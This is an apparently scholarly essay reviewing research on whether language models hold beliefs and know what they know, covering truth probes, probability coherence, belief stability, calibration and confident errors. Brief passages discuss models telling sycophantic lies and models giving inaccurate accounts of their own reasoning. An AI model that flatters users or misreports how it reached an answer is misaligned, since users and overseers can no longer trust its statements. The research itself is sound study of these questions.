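A common way to find out people's credences is to offer them bets or pay them by a proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it. Training with a scoring rule, as Damani and colleagues did, is not a substitute, because it changes the network instead of giving it an incentive to reveal a credence it already had. But researchers can read and alter every number inside an open network, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs there.

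Some researchers look for an internal signal that marks a statement as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that helps determine what the model writes. The signal counts as a belief to the extent that it meets four conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | Example of passing | Example of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The signal is mostly right about facts the model should have learned | It is high for "Paris is the capital of France" and low for "Penguins can fly" | It is about the same for true and false statements |
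| Coherence | The signal respects logic and does not depend on wording | It stays the same when "Paris is in France and Proust was French" becomes "Proust was French and Paris is in France" | It is high both for "Paris is in France" and for "Paris is not in France" |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the signal works across subjects | A reading developed on statements about cities also works on statements about plants | The reading works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities |
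| Use | The model relies on the signal to work out its output | When researchers switch the signal for "umbrellas help keep people dry" to false, the model recommends a newspaper in the rain | Switching the signal makes no difference |

Herrmann and Levinstein do not include calibration among their conditions, but they suggest that it could supplement accuracy. For example, a model has no evidence about whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, so the signal should not be high for either answer. They accept that models may have no signal that meets the conditions, and think that describing models as believers would then not be very useful.

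### Signals of truth inside the network

The usual tool is a probe that sorts true statements from false ones by the network's internal activity. Azaria and Mitchell built such probes in 2023 and reported high accuracy, but their statements included no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. Some training on other negated sentences did not fix the problem.

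The failure illustrates a general difficulty, which is that researchers have to train probes on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth. A probe might detect that most Westerners accept a statement, or that it is easy to verify online. Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid relying on known facts by training a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. But "most Westerners accept this" also roughly satisfies that rule, and Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile too.

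Later work explains part of the trouble with negation. A network processes text in a series of layers, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained separate probes at different layers. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts classified such facts almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same facts, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. They may have detected the association between "Paris" and "France", which is also present in "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. A probe's failure at an early layer therefore doesn't show that the network lacks a signal that handles "not", since that signal may only appear in later layers.

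The evidence is mixed on whether models represent truth in the same way across different kinds of statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. But probes trained on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, did not generalize to the five types. Probes trained on another kind of lie tended to rank false ordinary statements above true ones, with an AUROC of about 0.28. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so some general signal exists, even though training on a single type may miss it. Base models represented sycophantic lies and ordinary falsehoods more similarly than chat models did, which suggests that later training separates the two.

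According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), a 2025 study found that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but not between very different ones. That study concluded that language models have several notions of truthfulness and no universal one. The two findings are compatible if the five types of truth are more alike than the tasks in the 2025 study.

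Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity partly as a practical requirement. If a network tracked truth piecemeal, they would still say it had beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have trouble reading them. Uniformity matters more than this practical concern suggests, because models may lie. When a chat model agrees with a user's mistake, researchers need a signal that works both when the model has been persuaded and when it is only being agreeable, so that they can tell which has happened.

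A probe that perfectly detected truth would not always detect what a model believes. Suppose a model consistently gives 1867 as the year the Suez Canal opened, when the correct year is 1869. If the model believes this, a probe for belief should mark "The Suez Canal opened in 1867" as true, whereas a probe for truth should mark it as false. Researchers mostly train and judge probes by the facts, so a probe scores better if its output contradicts the model's false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs because they are easier to check, and hope to extend the method to false ones.

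### Do the figures obey the axioms of probability?

Coherence is easier to test because researchers don't need to know which statements are true. Suppose someone gives a claim a 70% probability and its negation 60%, and is willing to bet accordingly. They will pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the claim is true, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it is false. The two tickets cost £1.30 in total, but they will receive only £1 whether the claim is true or false.

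In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) assembled 517 claims whose truth is uncertain. One is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. For each claim they wrote a negation, a narrower version and a broader version. The broader version of the IQ claim is that left-handed people's average is the same or higher. They asked seven models for the probability of each statement and averaged five answers. They tested most of the models on 400 claims, and GPT-4o on 100.

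With the simplest prompt, the probabilities the models gave to a claim and its negation added up to less than 90% or more than 110% for 72% of claims, on average across the models. For GPT-4o the share was 59%. The models gave a narrower claim a lower probability than the original only 58% of the time, and a broader claim a higher probability 72% of the time. Guessing would succeed about half the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference on average.

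The results for narrower and broader claims may look slightly worse than they should, because Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures. They did so because the narrower claim in each of their pairs is always somewhat less likely, but the axioms allow ties, and models tend to give round numbers, which can produce them. Ties don't explain the failures on negation. However, all seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones can do much better.

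Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, cite one study in which GPT-5 satisfied the rule for negations almost perfectly. Their own experiment compared Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, with the open language model Qwen3.8-27B. They used 160 items with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 of the items, the labels are that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each label, they asked whether it applies and whether it does not, which gave 480 pairs of questions. In the table, a probability above 0.5 counts as a "yes".

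| Measure | Jev | Qwen, token probability | Qwen, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of a pair's total from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average total | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 from 1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both questions | 31 pairs | 4 pairs | 47 pairs |
| "No" to both questions | 1 pair | 196 pairs | 10 pairs |

The two columns for Qwen describe the same network and the same questions, yet the errors are in opposite directions. For the label "follows from", its token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is" and 0.42 for "the label is not", both below 0.5. Its stated figures almost never have that pattern, so it would be odd to conclude that the network disbelieves both a statement and its denial. The token probabilities are probably a poor measure of whatever the network has worked out. This supports Keeling and Street's worry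 about measurement and makes incoherent figures weak evidence that a model has no beliefs.

Jev is more coherent but still breaks the rules of probability. Its average error on negations is about five times what random variation between repeated requests would produce. When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Exactly one label applies to each item, so the probabilities should average one third, but Jev's averaged 0.38. Coherence tests can therefore detect a calibration error without an answer key.

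Passing these tests would not be enough for belief. A program that assigned a probability of one third to every label and two thirds to every negation would be both coherent and calibrated, but no more informative than System A, so Herrmann and Levinstein also ask for accuracy and use.

### Stability

People's beliefs usually last, and change for a reason. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether models need anything similar, since most models start each conversation afresh. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure a kind of stability that doesn't involve time. They use the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a stable belief remains probable under any assumption the believer doesn't reject. A model may support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France", but if it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden"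 as plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable.

They define the stability of a believed statement P as

stability(P) = share of the other statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t,

where x runs over the statements that the model does not disbelieve, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is a threshold for belief. A probe supplies the probabilities. It sorts statements into true, false and neither, the last group being statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". To estimate Pr(P | x), a similar probe reads the network's activity on the sentence "Given x, P".

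Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for statements about the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. A statement's probability alone accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

A low score may show that extra text disrupts the network or the probe, rather than that one belief conflicts with another. Most of the added statements concern other cities, medicines or words, and have no bearing on P. A rational believer who learned that Surat is in India would not become less sure that Oslo is in Norway. The threshold is also lenient, because it is the lowest probability of truth among all the statements that the probe classifies as believed. With three classes, this can be as low as about one third. Dies and colleagues add that the absolute scores depend on how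 they are estimated, and they trust the rankings more.

They also tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired statements of similar probability but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then challenged its answer three times, as a disagreeing user might. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for its answer changed more, on average, when the belief was less stable. But the typical differences were only 1 to 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations. The direction is fairly consistent, so stability is probably related to how the model responds to challenges, but it predicts little about any one belief. High stability can also be a fault, since a model that held on to a false belief against all the evidence would score well.

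### Do models act on what they report?

A signal could be accurate, coherent and stable, and still play no part in what a model does. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a direct test of whether a model uses a signal, in which Marks and Tegmark altered a network's activity to switch the supposed signal for "true" to the one for "false", then checked whether the model got worse at judging statements. If it does get worse, the model was relying on the signal. But this test covers only one task, and nobody understands the rest of the computation well enough to say how a belief should affect it. True beliefs would help a deceptive model as much as an honest one, though the results would be very different.

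Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, study use through behaviour. They draw on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that belief consists of stable patterns in behaviour, whatever the system is like inside. For example, they asked models to choose between two drugs described as low, medium or high in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and to name the feature that mattered most. Each drug was better in at least one respect.

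From the choices on 400 problems, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each feature:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ (weight of feature × A's advantage on it).

Suppose β₀ is zero and a model's weights are 1.5 for efficacy and 1.0 for safety. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and otherwise equal, the log-odds are 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% chance of choosing A. If the model chooses A, efficacy is the main reason, according to the formula.

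The formula predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, across four families of models and three subjects. Weighting every feature equally lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points, so the models gave some features more weight than others. But the feature that a model named matched the formula's main reason only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches were close calls, but where one feature clearly dominated, the two still disagreed in 11% of cases.

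When the formula and the model identified different features as the reason for the model's choice, the formula was usually more accurate. In 314 such cases, hiding the formula's feature changed the choice 59% of the time, while hiding the feature the model had named changed it 36% of the time. A model's account of its own reasons is therefore informative but unreliable. The same could be true of its stated confidence, although the experiment didn't test that.

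Freedman and Toni claim only a weak and local form of belief, since the tasks were artificial and the answers varied with the order of the features. Even that is debatable, because giving efficacy more weight than safety could express either a belief about what helps patients over five years, the stated goal, or something closer to a preference. Neither is much like believing a simple fact, such as that the Suez Canal opened in 1869.

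### How much incoherence can a believer have?

One reply to many of these results is that people are incoherent too. They sometimes judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, and their opinions can change with the wording of a question, but we still say they have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this point and require only that models be coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful.

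The reply works better for some failures than for others. Support theory, a psychological account of human judgment, predicts that people's probabilities for three or more exhaustive possibilities add up to more than 1, but that those for a claim and its negation add up to about 1. Li and colleagues observe that Jev's errors roughly fit this pattern. The models in Freedman and Toni's first study failed the negation test, which the theory predicts people will pass. However, a rule can hold on average across many human judgments while single judgments vary widely, so the comparison may make people look more consistent than they are.

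People can also repair an inconsistency when they notice it. Someone who says there is a 70% chance of rain and a 40% chance of a dry day will usually change one of the figures when a friend points out that they add up to 110%. Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about an item in a single request, and its answers were no more coherent than when it received the questions separately. Jev is not built for conversation, so this result is little evidence about chatbots, which can reconsider their answers when a user points out a conflict.

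There is no agreed limit on how incoherent a believer can be. Donald Davidson and David Lewis both held that a system with no coherence has no beliefs, because nothing would settle which beliefs to ascribe to it. This suggests a rough test. If someone affirms a claim in one wording and denies it in another, and we can't predict which answer they will act on, neither answer expresses a belief. If their answers mostly agree, and the exceptions are small or occur where the person is unsure, we can ascribe a belief and treat the exceptions as mistakes. Jev's errors are of this second kind, since its average error on negations was 0.142 when its answers were close to 50% and 0.018 when it was most confident.

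The test applies to each claim separately, so a model can pass on some claims and fail on others. In the stability study, the probes' probabilities typically needed adjustments of about 1.5 percentage points to become coherent for the locations of cities, but 5 or 6 points for medicines and words. A model might well believe that Paris is in France, but assign a probability to the claim that left-handed people have higher IQs without holding any belief about it.

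## What trained confidence tracks

A model can have coherent probabilities, stick to its answer under challenge, and still be wrong. Calibration training should help by lowering its confidence in answers that are likely to be false. But this training rewards any confidence that matches accuracy, so a model may be able to do well without detecting its errors, by basing its confidence on something that usually accompanies correct answers. It might use answer consistency, meaning how strongly it favours one answer, which is just as high when the model is confidently wrong.

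In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) looked for this pattern in ten open-weight models, which they trained to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them.

### Accuracy and answer consistency

The researchers read off the probability that a model gives to each option. The model's accuracy on a question is the probability of the right option, and its answer consistency is

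consistency = 1 − H / log M, with H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of option i and M is the number of options. H, the entropy, measures how widely the probability is spread. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability, whether or not that option is right. The table gives invented examples with four options.

| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
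|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 70% on the right option, 10% on each of the others | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 25% on every option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% on one wrong option, 10% on each of the others | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Accuracy falls steadily down the table, while consistency falls to zero and then rises again, so a graph of consistency against accuracy is U-shaped. A graph of the model's confidence against accuracy will have the same U shape if confidence follows consistency, and will be a straight line if it follows accuracy. The two graphs differ most at the left end, where the confident errors are. A test on questions that the model nearly always gets right couldn't distinguish them, because accuracy and consistency would both be high.

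Yax and colleagues added adjustable weights to each network and a readout that turns its last internal state into a number between 0 and 1. Training reduced the squared difference between this number and the original model's accuracy. The added weights left the network unable to answer questions, so it learned to predict the original model's accuracy rather than its own. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers held out whole topics for testing. In medicine these were ophthalmology, physiology and skin, and in arithmetic they were multiplications by a one-digit number.

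### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the correlation averaged 0.73 across models and sets of questions. This comparison may exaggerate how much the models learned, because they stated their confidence in words before training, whereas afterward it was read from inside the network. Some of that information may have been there before training.

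For Qwen3.5-9B on the held-out medical topics, trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The graph of confidence against accuracy was U-shaped. The model was confident about many questions that it nearly always got wrong, and its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although its accuracy was often lower than that. In arithmetic the pattern was reversed, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency. Most of the other models behaved similarly.

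Whether a model's confidence follows accuracy or consistency seems to depend on how closely the test questions resemble the training questions, rather than on anything about arithmetic itself. Models trained on arithmetic followed consistency when the researchers tested them on medicine or academic subjects, and models trained on those subjects followed consistency everywhere, including in arithmetic. A model that has learned how well it does at one-digit additions and two-digit multiplications can make a good estimate for one-digit multiplications, but how well it does at anatomy is a poorer guide to how well it will do at ophthalmology. When Yax and colleagues measured the distance from each test question to the nearest training questions, confidence was closer to accuracy for near questions and closer to consistency for distant ones. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for only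 about a quarter of the variation.

Confidence began to follow consistency early in training and continued to do so. In medicine and academic subjects, it began to follow accuracy only later, and only on the training questions. It eventually matched accuracy on those questions almost perfectly, but on the held-out topics it still followed consistency more closely. In arithmetic, where the questions are very similar, confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency within a few training steps.

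Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the readout halfway through the network, because the original readout sat just before the point where the network computes its answer and might simply have copied consistency from the output. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy dropped from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence still followed consistency. In arithmetic, the advantage of accuracy over consistency almost disappeared. Information about consistency therefore seems to exist well before the output, while learning the network's accuracy on familiar questions may need later layers.

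### Why confident errors are hard to detect

Suppose a model puts 97% of its probability on one option in each of 100 medical questions, and that option is right in 85 of them. Its average accuracy is about 83%. If nothing in the network distinguishes the 85 questions from the other 15, predicting 83% for every question minimizes its expected squared error. The model would be calibrated on these questions without detecting any of its errors. On a new topic where its favored option is right in only 60 of 100 questions, its average accuracy would be about 59%, but it would still predict 83%. Something like this may explain why RLCR's calibration was much worse on unfamiliar datasets, although Damani and colleagues did not test this.

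To predict an accuracy below 25% on a four-option question, a model would have to rate its chosen answer as less likely to be correct than a random guess. But if it had that information when answering, it should have chosen a different option. Yax and colleagues make the related point that a model has no direct access to the truth, and a false belief can produce the same internal signal as a true one. On this view, nobody should expect a system to identify its own confident errors if it has already used all its information to choose its answers.

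However, systems don't always use everything they know. DeepSeek-R1, for example, counted letters correctly because it spelled the word out first. Yax and colleagues excluded step-by-step reasoning to study recall alone, so their results don't show how many confident errors a model could catch by working out the answer in another way. They also tested only multiple-choice questions, mostly on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

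A system can also learn from its record that it is bad at a subject, even if it can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Yax and colleagues call this third-person metacognition, because an outside observer could learn the same thing by watching the model. When confidence follows the consistency of the model's answers, they call it first-person metacognition, because the model is using information about its own state. The first-person label goes a little further than the evidence, since they didn't check whether one model could predict another's consistency just as well. The distinction is still useful, because the first-person signal carried over to new subjects but missed confident errors, while the third-person signal was accurate but didn't carry far beyond the training questions.

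They also suggest that perfect self-knowledge may be impossible. A system with limited storage would have to describe the limits of everything it stores, including the description itself, just as a complete map of the world would have to include a map of itself. The argument is informal and doesn't account for limits that are easy to describe. For example, a one-line note can cover everything left out of a table that contains only the birthdays of Nobel laureates, though a language model's gaps are probably much harder to describe.

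### Standing by an answer

Ordinary stated confidence in larger models may also track something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models a question and then how confident they were in their answers. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know", a choice the earlier prompts hadn't mentioned.

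Across four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-4o, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.68. Token probabilities did better, at 0.62 to 0.80. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was right. When models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, the AUROC was typically 0.20 higher for standing by the answer than for correctness. For token probabilities, the typical difference was only 0.02.

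This gap alone proves little. If someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, the forecast predicts the umbrella perfectly and the rain imperfectly, but it is still an estimate of the chance of rain. Kumaran addressed this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can account for. What remained still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Four reasoning models also showed the dissociation, on tests that included very hard questions.

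Yax and colleagues suggest that standing by an answer is comparable to consistency. The comparison is loose because they calculate consistency from token probabilities, while Kumaran's most striking result concerns the part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't capture. Still, the two studies agree that confidence can carry information about a model but little about whether its answer is true.

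### Familiar names

A different cue, familiarity with the subject, seems to affect whether a model answers at all. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism that researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how some features influence others. A feature is a pattern of internal activity associated with a recognisable concept. One group of features is active by default and pushes the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. When a question is about someone the model knows well, a "known entity" feature suppresses this default and the model answers.

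Claude answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model claimed quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. This is good evidence that these features help control whether the model answers, rather than merely correlating with the decision.

The same failure can occur without any intervention. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the "known entity" feature may still suppress the refusal, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. Familiarity is usually a useful cue because a name that appears often in the training text tends to come with many facts. But the particular fact may still be missing, so the model can be more likely to make up an answer to an obscure question about someone famous than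 about someone it doesn't recognise.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues claimed that language models have no internal monitor for uncertainty. The mechanism Anthropic found looks like a simple monitor, although it tracks familiarity rather than truth. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools.

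### Training a model to say whether it knows

Training might be able to teach a model to look past familiarity. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. They then measured how well each "yes" or "no" separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong:

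d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when right) − Φ⁻¹(share of "yes" when wrong),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 is no better than chance, and Park and colleagues regard 1 as moderate. The middle columns of the table follow from the rates they report.

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
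| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned | 51% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

Gemini's "yes" or "no" about whether it knew the answer matched whether it was correct on 91% of questions, the highest figure of the three commercial models. This was mainly because its answers were usually right and its reply was almost always "yes". The reply was also "yes" for 88% of the questions it got wrong.

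Park and colleagues fine-tuned the open models by making many copies of each one with small random changes to the weights, scoring the copies, and moving the weights towards those of the best performers. A copy earned 2 points for a right answer it claimed to know, 1 for any answer it denied knowing, whether right or wrong, and 0 for a wrong answer it claimed to know. A copy therefore could not gain by deliberately answering wrongly and denying that it knew the answer. All five open models reached a d′ of about 0.9 or 1.0. In the three Qwen models, the AUROC of the probability of "yes" rose to about 0.75.

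Some of this improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training, which told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The 3-billion-parameter model's decisions to answer or abstain matched its accuracy on 78% of questions, up from 60%, but the 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 60% to 67%.

Park and colleagues also tried to rule out familiarity. They taught a small model facts about invented events by training it on half of a set of questions and answers, then fine-tuned its self-reports on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practised saying whether it knew them. Familiarity from the original training text can't explain this rise, but the model might have recognised the questions it had just trained on. That would have been enough to do well if the test included both halves of the set, as the model's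 accuracy of 51% suggests.

The experiments also leave open whether the fine-tuned models' confidence tracks accuracy or consistency. A model that learned to say it knew the answer whenever it strongly favoured one would improve on most of these measures. Even after fine-tuning, the best model still claimed to know the answers to nearly a third of the questions it got wrong, and it may have strongly favoured some of those wrong answers.

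### Predicting success at a task

Knowing what one can do is different from knowing facts, and it matters more when a model works on its own. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. More capable models were generally no better at this, except among Anthropic's Claude models, where the more capable ones appeared both less overconfident and better at telling the tasks apart, as measured by AUROC.

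In a second experiment, the models received nine job offers in a row. A model could decline a job or accept it, earning $1 for correct code and losing $1 for incorrect code. The researchers arranged for half the jobs to be solvable, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. Earlier jobs and their results stayed in the model's input. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing.

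Sonnet hadn't become any better at telling which jobs it could do. A model that accepted 65% of the jobs it can do and 35% of those it can't would earn 0.5 × 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.35, or 15 cents per job, but the same ability to tell jobs apart is worthless if the model accepts everything. Sonnet seems to have learned from experience to be more cautious, but not which jobs it would fail, much as it would through third-person metacognition. The models mostly acted on the probabilities they stated, so their losses came from estimates that were too high.

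This experiment provides little evidence about whether a model knows its own particular abilities. Barkan and colleagues chose solvable jobs that all the models had solved and unsolvable ones that all had failed, so a model could do well just by judging how hard a job would be for any model of its kind.

A third experiment used 499 longer tasks, in which models repaired faults in real software with up to 70 tool calls. After every call, the model estimated its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC for the estimate they made after submitting the work than for their first estimate, and reasoning models were no better than the others. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so current models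 may do better.

### Human feelings of knowing

One reading of these results is that a model's confidence depends on how strongly it favors an answer, or on whether a name is familiar. These cues can substitute for self-knowledge, but responding to them is not the same as being able to tell that the answer is right. A model that relied on them would resemble Truetemp with his second implant, which made him feel sure at the right times without understanding why.

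People follow similar cues, however. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologists Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems and then decide, in under a second, whether to recall the answer to a problem or work it out. People tended to choose recall when they had often seen the two numbers together, even if the problem had changed from multiplication to addition and they had never seen the answer. Claude makes a similar mistake when it recognises a name and wrongly concludes that it knows the fact. Ease of recall can also mislead people. In 1998, Aaron Benjamin, Robert Bjork and Bennett Schwartz found that people expected to remember best the trivia answers that had come to them fastest, but later remembered the slower ones better.

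A 2021 study by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian, cited by Yax and colleagues, found that people's confidence in what they perceive reflects self-consistency more closely than accuracy. Self-consistency here is the chance that a person would give the same answer again, which is related to the spread of a model's probabilities but not identical to it. Yax and colleagues suggest that consistency may be the true basis of metacognition in people too, since people also have access only to their own perceptions and beliefs.

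If following such cues ruled out self-knowledge, people would have much less of it than we usually suppose. More plausibly, consistency gives a system real but limited self-knowledge. It shows how settled an answer is, but how likely a settled answer is to be true depends on how good the system is at the subject. A settled answer also may not be a stable belief in Dies and colleagues' sense, since it might change when the model considers another statement. The parallel with people doesn't show that the mechanisms are the same, and it doesn't make the errors less serious for someone who relies on the answers.

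Evidence is mixed on whether models' confidence is as accurate as people's. Barkan and colleagues cite a study of trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which models' confidence was usually about as accurate as people's or better. But Park and colleagues place even their fine-tuned models below human standards for simple facts.

Reflective knowledge would require both a good cue and some awareness of why the cue deserves trust. Some evidence suggests that models fall short of this when they describe themselves. When Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, it found one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, probably because people explain addition that way. People can misdescribe their own thinking too, but they often have another way to check a feeling of knowing. Someone who is equally sure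 of two dates may remember reading one in a textbook and hearing the other in a film, and look up the second. Park and colleagues think that remembering how they learned a fact helps people judge how reliable it is, and that models may need more sophisticated memory systems to match them.

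## Experiments that could decide between the views

Paul thinks AI systems already know some things, the optimists expect scale and better training to supply what is missing, and the critics think knowledge needs a different architecture. Six tests would bear on this dispute. A test can help only if the three sides expect different results, which rules out the most common measurement, expected calibration error (ECE).

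### Why a low calibration error decides nothing

All three sides can expect a language model to reach a low ECE. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers adjusted each model's temperature to minimise ECE on 1,000 practice questions. The adjustment carries no information about any particular question, so it can't help a model recognise its errors. A critic can therefore accept the improved ECE without changing their view. The same ECE could come from a system that weighs evidence, from one that has learned how often it is right about each topic, or from System A, which gives every statement the same confidence.

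A high ECE doesn't settle whether a system knows things either. System C, the underconfident expert, had a very high ECE but separated true statements from false ones exactly as well as System B. The six tests therefore mainly measure what makes a model's confidence rise or fall.

| Test | AI systems already know some things | Scale and training will close the gap | Knowledge needs a new architecture |
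|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confident errors | They are rare on plain questions about well-known facts | Confidence falls on them even in new fields, and more so in larger models | Confidence stays high on them at every size |
| 2. Evidence | Models do well where sources agree, and may fail where they conflict | Larger or better-trained models follow the reliable source | Confidence follows repetition |
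| 3. Nearby cases | Answers about well-known facts survive rewording, translation and pressure | Answers about obscure facts come to survive too | Answers shift with the wording, or stay the same when the fact changes |
| 4. Linked facts | The main consequences move with the fact | More distant consequences move as models improve | The model repeats the new fact but keeps the old consequences |
| 5. Use | Confidence guides decisions in familiar tasks | Training extends this to new tasks and higher stakes | Confidence affects words but not decisions |
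| 6. Matched comparison | No particular prediction | Ordinary networks catch up as they grow | The new design wins, and its lead lasts |

The predictions in the last column concern ordinary language models, except in the matched comparison. Paul's claim is the hardest to refute because it covers only some facts. It would become doubtful if models failed the tests of nearby cases and linked facts even for famous places.

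### Test 1: confident errors

A researcher could train a model to give calibrated confidence in some fields, such as medicine and law, then ask it questions from other fields, repeating each question many times. The researcher would keep only the questions that the model always answers the same way and measure how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Because these answers are all equally consistent, a model whose confidence merely follows consistency would have an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level. Repeating the test on models of several sizes would show whether scale helps.

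Yax and colleagues' results suggest that small models would do badly, because their trained confidence followed consistency on unfamiliar topics. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide evidence about size in *Too Consistent to Detect*, though their models had no special calibration training. They put science and trivia questions to nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the answer the model gave without random sampling. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

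A model can improve while its remaining errors become harder to notice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on 1,000 questions a small model makes 40 self-consistent errors and 300 others, while a large model makes 40 self-consistent errors and 60 others. The large model is much more accurate, but 40% of its errors are self-consistent, compared with 12% of the small model's.

Tan and colleagues also compared ways of detecting the errors. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

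| Source of confidence | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Every method did worse on self-consistent errors, as the critics would expect. But the probe's score of 0.73 means the network's internal activity carries some information about these errors, even on a subject the probe wasn't trained on. Training might therefore teach a model to use that information.

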